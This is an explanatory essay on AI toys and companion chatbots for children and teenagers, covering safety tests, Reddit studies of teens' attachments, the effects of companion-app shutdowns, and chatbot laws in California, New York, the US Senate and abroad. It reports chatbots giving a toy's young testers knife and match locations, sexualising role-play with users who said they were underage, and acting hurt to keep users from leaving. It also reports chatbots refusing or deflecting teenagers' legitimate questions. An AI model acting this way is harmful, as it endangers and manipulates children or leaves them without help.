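### A teddy bear with a language model

Toys, by contrast, have become more open-ended. Hello Barbie could speak only prewritten lines, but newer toys send a child's speech to a language model and read out whatever it generates. The children who use them are often too young to read an on-screen warning, and a parent who could read it may be in another room.

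For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published that November, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested AI toys sold for young children. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The toys generally did better in short exchanges, but their safeguards weakened in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, an ordinary length of time for a child to play with a toy. *CompanionSafe* found the same pattern in companion chatbots.

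PIRG's researchers deliberately asked about dangerous subjects, so the results don't show how often a four-year-old would hear about them. Still, a toy for that age doesn't need to discuss fetishes, and limiting it to prewritten replies would have made that impossible.

FoloToy took its products off sale after the report, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. Later that month FoloToy put Kumma back on sale, saying it had spent a week reviewing the toy and strengthening its safeguards. A week is very little time to test hour-long conversations with young children, and FoloToy kept the open-ended design.

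Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025. That December, it said that no product from the partnership would go on sale that year and that the first would be for older customers and families. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, but a toymaker can pay to use a similar model in a toy bear for a four-year-old.

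## What do people lose when open chat is withdrawn?

A teenager who loses open-ended chat might lose a place to invent stories, something to complain to late at night, or a habit they were already trying to break. No one seems to have surveyed the minors whom Character.AI cut off about what they lost. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site where people post under pseudonyms.

### Comfort, pronouns and a first crush

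Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers and dealt with relationships with chatbots. A language model guessed which posters were teenagers from clues such as exams, parents and stated ages, but nobody could confirm their real ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model was right about roughly 95 per cent of those it labelled as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had that label.

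Many of the posts describe comfort. Friends might not know what to say and seeing a therapist required an appointment, but a chatbot answered at once. One person tried different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than trying them with people, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations with an AI and then told a crush how they felt. Some found it easier to describe panic or a painful memory as a scene in a story than to tell someone directly.

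Other posts describe chatbots behaving badly. One user set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another said during a role-play that they were underage, and the sexual language continued. Some characters acted hurt when users said they were leaving, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to them unkind to the chatbot.

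About 40 per cent of the posts mentioned chatbots as an always-available source of support, and 44 per cent mentioned harms from dependence, such as guilt or lost study time. In 20 per cent, characters began to behave in romantic, sexual or stereotyped ways. A post could count towards several themes. These shares don't show how common each experience is among teenagers, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse.

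Some posters suggested blocking sexual material for younger users and keeping the rest. One wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health, and that they now couldn't use it because they were a minor.

People also use open chat for creative play. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat service. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and 59 per cent made their own characters. They used the characters to manage their feelings, experiment creatively and work out who they were. Character.AI's Stories feature still allows much of this creativity but provides little of the comfort.

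### What parents notice

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of posts about young people and AI companions, 1,489 from general communities for teenagers and 139 from communities for parents.

| Mentioned in the post | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
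| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI taking the place of people, as a risk | 9% | 9% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the gaps to what parents can notice. Sexual messages stand out when a parent reads the log, and a parent can notice hours of late-night use without reading the conversation, but a chat about an argument with a friend looks like any other chat. The sample of parents is small, and parents probably post most often after discovering something upsetting. Still, a company that designs its restrictions around parents' complaints could remove what teenagers value most and hear very little about it.

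Parents interviewed for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked for better answers from chatbots. The researchers showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen invented exchanges, including one in which a child asks whether they can climb onto the roof to see the stars better. Parents wanted a chatbot to find out what a child means, correct misunderstandings, use suitable language, explain any refusal and send the child to a person when necessary. Most also wanted an immediate alert when a child raised something worrying.

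Most of those wishes need a chatbot that can respond to what a child has said. A fixed menu couldn't meet them, though a guided dialogue could meet several. But each exchange had only one question and one reply, and the researchers asked how to improve the reply, so the interviews can't show whether these parents would give up open chat altogether if the improvements failed.

Participants in Poulsen and colleagues' workshops wanted to choose between guided and open-ended conversation, between voice and text, and between a quick check-in and a long talk. They also wanted short answers with more detail on request, and they wanted to keep their exact words private while letting clinicians see summaries and risk warnings. They were discussing a chatbot within a mental health service, and only 19 of the 32 gave their ages, which averaged 25. A company that moves every minor into a narrow mode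 offers no such choice, and the workshops don't show how anyone would react to that.

### When a menu is the easier option

A menu may work better than open chat for some older people. Users of a general assistant have to discover what it can do by trial and error. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* cites interviews and usage logs in which this clashed with older adults' preference for errorless learning, which means practising a task with as few mistakes as possible. A menu avoids much of the guesswork by listing the available options.

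The same paper, *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025), warns that limits on interaction may also reduce older people's sense of control. It reports that some found toy-like assistants infantilising. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025), a review of published studies, describes people who wanted to decide when an assistant spoke to them and to switch off reminders themselves. An 80-year-old might welcome large buttons for medication questions but be angry if the assistant did nothing else.

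Some people who can't speak communicate by choosing symbols on a board or tablet, so buttons may suit them better than an empty text box. Others rely on free text. A few parents in the Reddit comparison valued open conversation for children with autism or ADHD because it removed social pressure. One parent noticed a five-year-old talking more easily to an AI than to peers.

None of these studies compared how well the same people did with a menu and with a text box. Until a study does, it makes more sense to offer disabled and older adults a narrow mode than to assign them one.

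### When Replika turned cold

Replika removed erotic role-play without notice in February 2023, under legal and regulatory pressure. Users could still talk to their companions about other things, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that they called them "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else, mourned it and suffered worse mental health. Months later, another companion app, Soulmate, closed with about a week's notice, and some users held digital funerals.

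Replika's users reacted strongly when their companions stopped engaging in erotic role-play, even though the app was still running. Erotic role-play has no place in a service for 14-year-olds, but Meta's plan to limit what its characters discuss with teenagers could feel much the same to a teenager who already has a favourite character.

People in romantic relationships with AI now devote more of their discussion to such changes. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts about AI romance from 2017 to 2025 and found that discussion shifted from the relationships themselves towards platform rules, technical problems and consequences in real life.

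### Thirty disruptions on nineteen platforms

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including Replika's. The changes include closures, new models, message limits and stricter content rules. Half had a safety or legal reason. Two researchers rated each change on four dimensions of risk.

| Dimension | What makes the risk high | Events rated high |
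|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | The change removes or heavily restricts something that kept the relationship going | 22 |
| Population vulnerability | It directly affects people at greater risk because of age, health or development | 9 |
| Communication deficit | The company doesn't explain the change adequately beforehand | 20 |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offers no practical help, such as a way to save chats | 22 |

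Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough Reddit discussion for Do and colleagues to measure what followed. They gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from the platforms' communities, posted between 90 days before each event and 14 days after. They used software to score the text for anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal expression, loneliness and grief.

An *interrupted time series* extends the trend from before an event and asks how far the later data depart from it. In simplified form, the model is

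expected level = baseline + β × t + controls + D × (θ + ψ × t)

where t counts the days from the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 from that day on. The slope β is the earlier trend, θ is the sudden jump, and ψ is any change in the slope afterwards. The controls are scores from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which help to remove changes that had nothing to do with companions, such as a week of frightening news. The model estimates all the events together, so that events with little data borrow strength from the rest.

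The table gives the jump for an event with an average risk profile.

| Expression | Jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Intensity of grief-related language | Up 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

These changes are modest. If 2 per cent of posts had shown suicidal expression before (an invented figure), an 11.5 per cent rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2 per cent. The rises in suicidal expression and grief are less certain than the other two because their intervals include zero.

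The differences between kinds of event were bigger. The jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 per cent larger after changes that broke up the relationship than after changes that didn't, with an interval from 10 to 91 per cent. For loneliness, the jump was 35 per cent larger. Unexpectedly, grief-related language was also more positive after changes that broke up the relationship, a reminder that such scores measure feelings only roughly.

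### What the figures say about Character.AI

Several of the 30 events took place at Character.AI, which removed copyrighted characters, restricted romantic and mature conversations for teenagers, changed its model and finally ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Do and colleagues rated this last change high for vulnerability, but they give no separate estimate for it or for any other Character.AI event. The 11.5 per cent figure therefore does not measure the effect of ending teenagers' chats.

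A separate estimate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the model allows each event only one starting date, whereas Character.AI announced its change, cut the daily allowance in stages and then ended the chats. Adults, who kept their access, also post in the same communities as minors, and no one verifies ages there. This may be one reason events affecting vulnerable groups weren't followed by reliably larger jumps. With at most nine such events to analyse, the result can't show that children cope as well as adults.

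Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or if there was a documented negative reaction. This excluded changes that nobody minded, which probably made the average effect look larger. The mix of people posting may also have changed, if upset users came to Reddit and contented ones stayed away. The software works from words and short phrases, so people who write that an update killed their character might raise the score for suicidal expression without anyone being suicidal.

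The study also can't measure harms avoided. A teenager who started sleeping properly in December, or who never received a dangerous reply because the chat was no longer available, would not appear in the data.

### Where users go instead

Withdrawal does less good if users move to something worse. People who want to leave Character.AI can get advice on Reddit. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, has a category for posts about moving elsewhere, in which people name other platforms and share user-built migration tools. Do and colleagues found 79 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship and that had at least a million downloads each.

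One poster in the teenage collection copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. A second built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. A home-made companion presumably has no age check and nobody to notice if the user is in crisis.

No one seems to have counted how many minors moved, or where they went. The best measurements of displacement come from pornography. Since 2023, 25 American states have required adult sites to check ages. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while some large rivals ignored the law. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 American internet users as the laws took effect at different times. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top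 25 sites, this is what happened next:

| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on blocked sites through a VPN, which disguises the user's location | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The restrictions affected only half of the time spent, and four-fifths of that half continued in some form. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites, perhaps because well-known ones were still available.

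Studies of web searches support the same conclusion but measure less. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that searches for the main site that complied fell by about 51 per cent, while searches for the main site that did not comply rose by 48.1 per cent. These percentages have different starting points, so they don't mean that nearly all the users switched. Google's search data also assign people to a state by their internet address, so someone using a VPN appears to be elsewhere.

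Everyone in the browsing panel was an adult, and teenagers with a favourite chatbot may behave quite differently. A VPN gets round a block based on location, but it wouldn't get round Character.AI's age model. Companions are also harder to replace than videos. One of the teenage posters said that a copy of the character on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. The most attached users might therefore not move to another service, or they might try to go back using a false birth date.

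### What might soften a withdrawal

Warning people seems to help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that users felt less loss if they knew an immersive AI conversation was about to end, particularly if they were strongly attached. But the end of one conversation is a much smaller loss than that of a companion after a year. In the Reddit data, poor communication about a change made no reliable difference to depressive expression on the day, but the odds of it then rose by an extra 1.4 per cent a day.

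Practical help was more clearly linked to how people reacted. Where the company offered none, the jump in the odds of expressing loneliness was 49 per cent larger, although the interval runs from 7 to 108 per cent. The gap then narrowed by 3.8 per cent a day, and at that rate would close in about ten days. Do and colleagues counted any practical measure as help, from a refund to mental health resources, so the result can't show which kind works.

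Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, let users export their conversations when it turned towards business customers. Character.AI let minors keep their old chats, though minors could lose them if the company's sale goes through as planned. Letting people save their chats seems kind, but it also helps them rebuild the character on a service with fewer limits. A plain copy to read may be a reasonable compromise, though a determined teenager could still paste it into another chatbot.

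A gradual reduction, like Character.AI's, gives users time to save what they want and tell someone, but it could also mean weeks of waiting for the end. No study appears to have compared it with a sudden stop. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, and that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to undo it. A company could therefore let teenagers choose their last day within a fixed period, and say plainly if the decision is permanent. Meta's pause, with new characters promised for later, may be harder to get over than a clear ending.

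When a chat companion is withdrawn, young children need help from someone they know. Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, lost its service when its maker ran out of money. The company released software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions, but Cagiltay and colleagues found that the shutdown still put heavy emotional and technical burdens on families, with parents dealing with a broken robot and an upset child at the same time. For a teenager who has told a character about self-harm, it may help most to introduce them to a person who can take over, which parents in the interviews also wanted. None of the studies covered here tested this approach.

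### Does distress show that the company was right?

Defenders of withdrawing open chat can reply that people would also be distressed if the chatbot had made them dependent. Some evidence supports this. One poster in the collection of teenagers' posts had a panic attack on finding the site down, and another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, people became sadder at each goodbye even as they enjoyed the conversations less. How much people miss a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how much it helped them.

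But people also grieve for things that were good for them. If a child cries for a friend after moving house, that doesn't mean the friendship was harmful. If distress proves that users were dependent and calm proves that they lost nothing, no reaction could count as evidence against withdrawing chat.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a man who uninstalled a role-play app by his own choice because it was taking over his thoughts and his time. He had a wife and children he loved, and he may well have been right to stop, but he felt empty and broken afterwards.

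Even clear dependence is a weak argument for ending access overnight. Berkane and colleagues describe a young person who asked, during an outage, how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide. No one should have to rely on a companion app for that, but it would be dangerous to remove the app before finding the young person someone to talk to. For a similar reason, doctors normally lower the dose in steps when taking a patient off sleeping pills after years of use.

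A better test would compare people months after they lost chat with similar people who kept it. The Reddit data stop after 14 days. A company that planned to withdraw chat in stages could randomly choose which accounts lost it in the first month and which in the third, then ask both groups about sleep, school, friends and mood before the second group lost access. Teenagers in the second group would face the risks of open chat for two months longer, so the company would need working crisis alerts before it began.

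## How does the law tell a bounded chatbot from an open-ended one?

American laws passed since 2025 increasingly affect what a company chooses to offer minors when it withdraws open chat. Each law defines the chatbots it covers and then lists exceptions, rather than sorting products into open and narrow modes. A company's duties can therefore depend on who wrote the replies or whether the software remembers its users.

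Three hypothetical products help to compare the definitions. The first is a homework tutor. Pupils type freely, a language model writes hints, and a classifier blocks anything that isn't schoolwork. The tutor also keeps a record of what each pupil found hard. The second is a branching story in which a child picks characters and plot turns with buttons, and a model writes every scene. The third is a mental health app like the original Woebot, in which users type freely and get replies that people wrote in advance.

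### California's test is what the chatbot could become

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to "companion chatbots". The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines these as AI systems with a natural language interface that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't mention who wrote the replies. It also doesn't require the chatbot to be designed as a companion, so the law firm ZwillGen concludes that it probably covers most general-purpose language models.

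The law excludes three kinds of bounded product, including bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A talking bear like Kumma would probably not qualify for the speaker exclusion.

The third exclusion, for video-game characters, has the most detailed conditions. The character must be "limited to replies related to the video game". It must be unable to discuss "topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct" or to "maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the video game".

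These conditions give a game studio an incentive to keep its characters within the exclusion. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service, but an excluded character needs no protocol. If a player tells the blacksmith in a fantasy game that she wants to die, the blacksmith can lawfully ignore what she said and keep talking about the game. The studio could show a helpline number outside the character's dialogue, but SB 243 doesn't require it to.

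In the same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred children from any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any generative chatbot is foreseeably capable of a bad reply. Newsom's veto message warned that the bill could lead to a total ban for minors.

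### What California added in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed 13 bills on children and the internet, Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The package also bans addictive feeds for under-16s and sets penalties of up to $1 million per child for large social media companies that negligently harm children, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

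The chatbot law in the package is SB 1119, or Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and with it the exclusions. From July 2027, companies that let under-18s use such a chatbot must apply these settings by default, and only a parent can change them:

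- one hour of continuous use, and two hours a day in total
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some flexibility from age 16
- no push notifications.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and the larger companies must have an independent audit by 2029. A company does not have to check ages if it gives every user the children's protections.

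When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires the company to notify a linked parent, give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline, or both. A company could therefore choose the helpline and not tell the parent, at least until it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. Lecher overstates this requirement in reporting that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

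The law also seems to leave children with fewer specific protections for the first half of 2027, unless another law fills the gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and the replacement duties don't start until July. Nothing in the text delays the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January, as California laws normally do.

### New York's twelve features

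New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, defines the products it covers more broadly and restricts what they do. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". On a plain reading, that includes ChatGPT, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles whether it does.

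The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", which fall into six groups.

| Subject | What the chatbot may not do with minors |
|---|---|
| Identity | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine |
| Relationship | Claim a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; use other companion-like features that the attorney general lists in regulations |
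| Manner | Give personal opinions or make emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions unprompted |
| Memory | Use health or personal information from more than 12 hours ago or from an earlier session |
| Harmful content | Promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy or isolation; produce sexually explicit material |
| Engagement | Put keeping the user's attention above its safety guardrails |

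A company may offer these features to a user only if it has checked the user's age and doesn't know the user to be a minor. A user's claim to be an adult doesn't count as a check. A company that doesn't check ages must therefore remove the features for everyone in New York. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The law exempts a chatbot that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Systems that businesses use internally are exempt even if they can respond on other topics.

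Reports differ on when the law starts. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027, as do *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Bot Mutiny saw a news report that gave 1 June 2027 and could not reconcile the two dates. The governor's approval memo might explain the difference, because New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing to changes that legislators pass the following year. Until such a change becomes law, companies should plan for January.

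Several of the twelve features are hard to apply to a real conversation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, told Levy that the law doesn't make clear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If the 13-year-old says that school has become unbearable, "What happened?" is surely a direct response. "Have you been feeling hopeless?" might count as an unsolicited question about the user's emotions, though a school counsellor would ask something similar. A company worried about breaking the law might have its chatbot skip the question and give a helpline number.

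### The GUARD Act looks at inputs and outputs

The committee version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) comes closest to measuring input freedom and output freedom. It defines an AI chatbot as software that "generates responses that are not fully predetermined" and accepts "open-ended, natural-language or multimodal user input". A fixed menu meets neither condition, and a program with prewritten replies fails the first. The bill also excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't respond on a range of topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". It doesn't define "contextualized replies".

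The bill would forbid companies to offer *AI companions* to anyone under 18. To count as one, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent affection, take part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

A general assistant could meet that definition once a teenager confides in it. To keep teenage users, its maker might train it to cut emotional conversations short. This would reduce attachment but also leave some distressed teenagers with nobody to talk to.

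Senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 11 May, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it, so it isn't law. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a clash between those proposals and a package the House has already passed. If the GUARD Act becomes law, states can keep any law that protects users at least as well.

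The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover search summaries and research tools. That criticism fits the original version, which would have required age verification for every AI chatbot. The committee limited the account and age checks to AI companions. A search summary could still count as a chatbot, but its maker would mainly have to tell users that it isn't human or a licensed professional.

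### Three products, three laws

No court has applied these definitions to products like the three above, so the answers below are readings of the text.

| | Homework tutor | Story with buttons | Scripted mental health app |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243, SB 1119) | Covered if it can act as a companion | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| New York (S9051B) | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
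| GUARD Act (committee version) | A chatbot, but probably not a companion | Not covered | Not covered |

California law probably wouldn't cover a tutoring chatbot that only marks equations. If the tutor has a name and a friendly manner and remembers that the pupil's dog died, it could meet a social need. SB 1119 limits what a chatbot can remember but exempts information that enables user preferences, "including, but not limited to, educational settings", which might let a tutor remember that a pupil struggles with fractions.

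The tutor does much worse under New York's law. It is generative and adaptive, and tutoring isn't on the list of exempt purposes, though a lawyer could try to fit it under "research". The law bars a chatbot from claiming an authority figure's role, so calling the tutor a teacher could be a problem. It also bars the chatbot from using "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session. If that phrase includes a pupil's difficulties with fractions, the tutor must start over each session and can't reduce its help as the pupil improves from one session to the next.

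Under the GUARD Act, an AI tutor with no persona could serve minors as long as it made the required disclosures. One that only taught algebra might fall outside the definition of a chatbot, but "schoolwork" may be too broad to count as a narrow purpose.

Limiting a story app to buttons mainly protects its maker. A child who can only press buttons gives no open-ended input, so the app isn't a chatbot under the GUARD Act, even though a model writes every word. The bill's new offence of exposing minors to sexually explicit material through an AI chatbot therefore wouldn't apply, though other obscenity laws would. Character.AI's Stories feature lets users write the premise, which probably makes it a chatbot under the bill. Its designers could avoid that by removing the text box, but the generated scenes would be no safer.

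The story's status under New York law depends on whether its buttons and written scenes count as a "natural language interface". If they do, few of the twelve features would be a problem, because the characters talk to each other instead of befriending the reader. But scenes with explicit sex or approving accounts of drug use would break the law.

The answers differ most for the scripted mental health app. The GUARD Act doesn't cover it because people wrote every reply in advance. The later, partly generative version of Woebot would be a chatbot unless it fell under the exclusion for narrow purposes. Its questions about users' troubles could also make it a companion, which minors couldn't use at all. A designer who wants to help teenagers would have good reason to keep the old script, even though it misinterpreted users' messages more often.

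California makes no exception for chatbots with scripted replies. Users reported a bond with both versions of Woebot, which suggests that scripted replies can meet a social need. SB 1119 also requires measures to prevent a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device and federal health privacy law applies. A small company that can't afford FDA authorisation might call its exercises "wellbeing tips" instead, or exclude minors.

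New York's definition requires generative AI, which seems to exclude the scripted app, but the next sentence adds anything that counts as an AI companion under an earlier New York law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the earlier law refers to a chatbot's ability to keep a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. If the app is covered this way, opening a conversation by asking how the user feels, as Woebot did, could be illegal when the user is 15.

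### When is a chatbot "unable" to change the subject?

SB 243 and S9051B both exempt certain chatbots that *cannot* discuss topics outside their scope, and the GUARD Act does much the same. A menu-based chatbot fits that wording better than a language model does. A scope classifier will miss some off-topic messages, so under a strict reading, a tutoring chatbot that uses one can still respond off topic and would not be exempt.

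New York's wording is particularly awkward because most systems whose replies people wrote in advance fall outside the law anyway. The exemption therefore matters mainly for generative systems, which can rarely be guaranteed to stay on topic. A company could qualify by using constrained decoding to force the model to pick from approved replies. Courts may well accept a good classifier instead, or the attorney general may set an allowable error rate in regulations. Until a court or the attorney general settles the question, a company can't know whether its testing is good enough.

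Many products also serve more than one purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* gives the example of a customer support bot that also answers general questions, and finds that many bills leave its status unresolved. A shop could argue that such a bot is bounded because it is for customer service, while a parent could argue that it is open-ended because it spent an hour discussing a child's loneliness.

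McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are pressing states for rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in six states, five of which exempt web applications in a way that could spare Meta or Google. Such an exemption is unrelated to how open-ended a chatbot is, since a child can have the same conversation in a browser as in an app.

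### Rules for therapy, and rules abroad

Illinois and Utah regulate chatbots by the job they do. MLex reports that the Illinois law, enacted in August 2025, prohibits unlicensed AI therapy chatbots. It applies to adults as well as children, and a chatbot that follows a detailed script is still unlicensed. The law's main weakness is that a company can avoid the word "therapy" by calling its app a companion, and someone in distress may not care what the app is called.

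Utah's HB 452 requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to make certain disclosures, and gives them a legal defence if they have written a detailed safeguard policy. It excludes software that provides only scripted output, such as guided meditations, so a scripted app might fall outside the law while a generative version of it would be covered. The defence also rewards paperwork, since a company with an excellent policy could still have a chatbot that gives terrible advice.

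Australia's online safety codes focus on what a chatbot can produce. In September 2025, the eSafety Commissioner registered codes that began to apply to companion chatbots in March 2026. Broadly, a service that could give children sexually explicit material or content encouraging self-harm has to prevent this or use age assurance. A company can therefore avoid some age checks by limiting its chatbot's output, which is a useful incentive to build a narrow mode. A warm, polite character that a child talks to for four hours a night would raise fewer problems under these codes than under New York's law.

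China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which its internet regulator published in December 2025, covered products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft might therefore have covered a scripted friend, but probably not a tutor with no personality. It required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from imitating an older user's relatives, a risk that the American laws above don't address. The final wording may differ.

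### The case against broad restrictions

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies. The report comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with and wouldn't protect children well.

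Ambrose opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users, limits on time and content, and what the report calls scapegoating sycophancy. The report recommends parental controls, clear definitions with exceptions, and rules for conversations about suicide. It also proposes a "child flag", a setting that a parent switches on once per device to signal to apps that the user is underage.

SB 1119 is closer to these proposals than the argument might suggest. Companies start with age information from the phone's operating system or an app store, and parents can change the default limits. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the law. The main disagreement is about what happens when parents do nothing. California's rules keep the limits on, while an opt-in flag gives the child the adult product. The children whose parents never open the settings may be the ones who most need protection.

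Ambrose's position on sycophancy is hard to reconcile with a trial in which warmer chatbots left users sadder at each successive goodbye, although that trial studied adults. The objection to time limits is stronger, because no published trial seems to have tested whether a two-hour cap helps teenagers.

Restrictions would hurt some children who have few alternatives. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, objected to an earlier version of the New York bill. It warned that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew or restricted their tools. The group represents businesses that would have to comply, but its concern is reasonable because the signed law has no clear exemption for tutoring.

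### A child's right to ask

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to seek and receive information of all kinds. A teenager might ask a chatbot about contraception, or about being gay in a family that disapproves, because nobody at home is safe to ask. Yanes cites a RAND study in which 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. If a law makes it safest for companies to have their chatbots refuse such questions, some young people will be left without an answer.

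The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind New York or Congress. It also supports both sides, and it calls on countries to protect children from harmful material and to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration. A teenager who can't use a companion can still search the web, and the GUARD Act would still let them use general assistants that don't count as companions.

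Legislators can also include the right to information in the law. SB 1119 states that its restrictions don't prevent a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The New York law has no such clause, and adding one would be a simple improvement.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

American courts have struck down many laws that limit what children may see or read. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that the constitution protects games as it protects books, and that the state had not shown that the games caused harm. The majority did not think that players' participation in the action changed this, noting that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been making decisions about the plot since 1969. A branching story with scenes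 written by people is almost exactly that kind of book.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) helps defenders of these restrictions. The court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where a large share of the material is sexual, and it applied a more lenient test than in *Brown*. But the case concerned material that states may already keep from minors, so it supports age checks for sexually explicit chats much better than age checks for chatbots that flatter users or express opinions.

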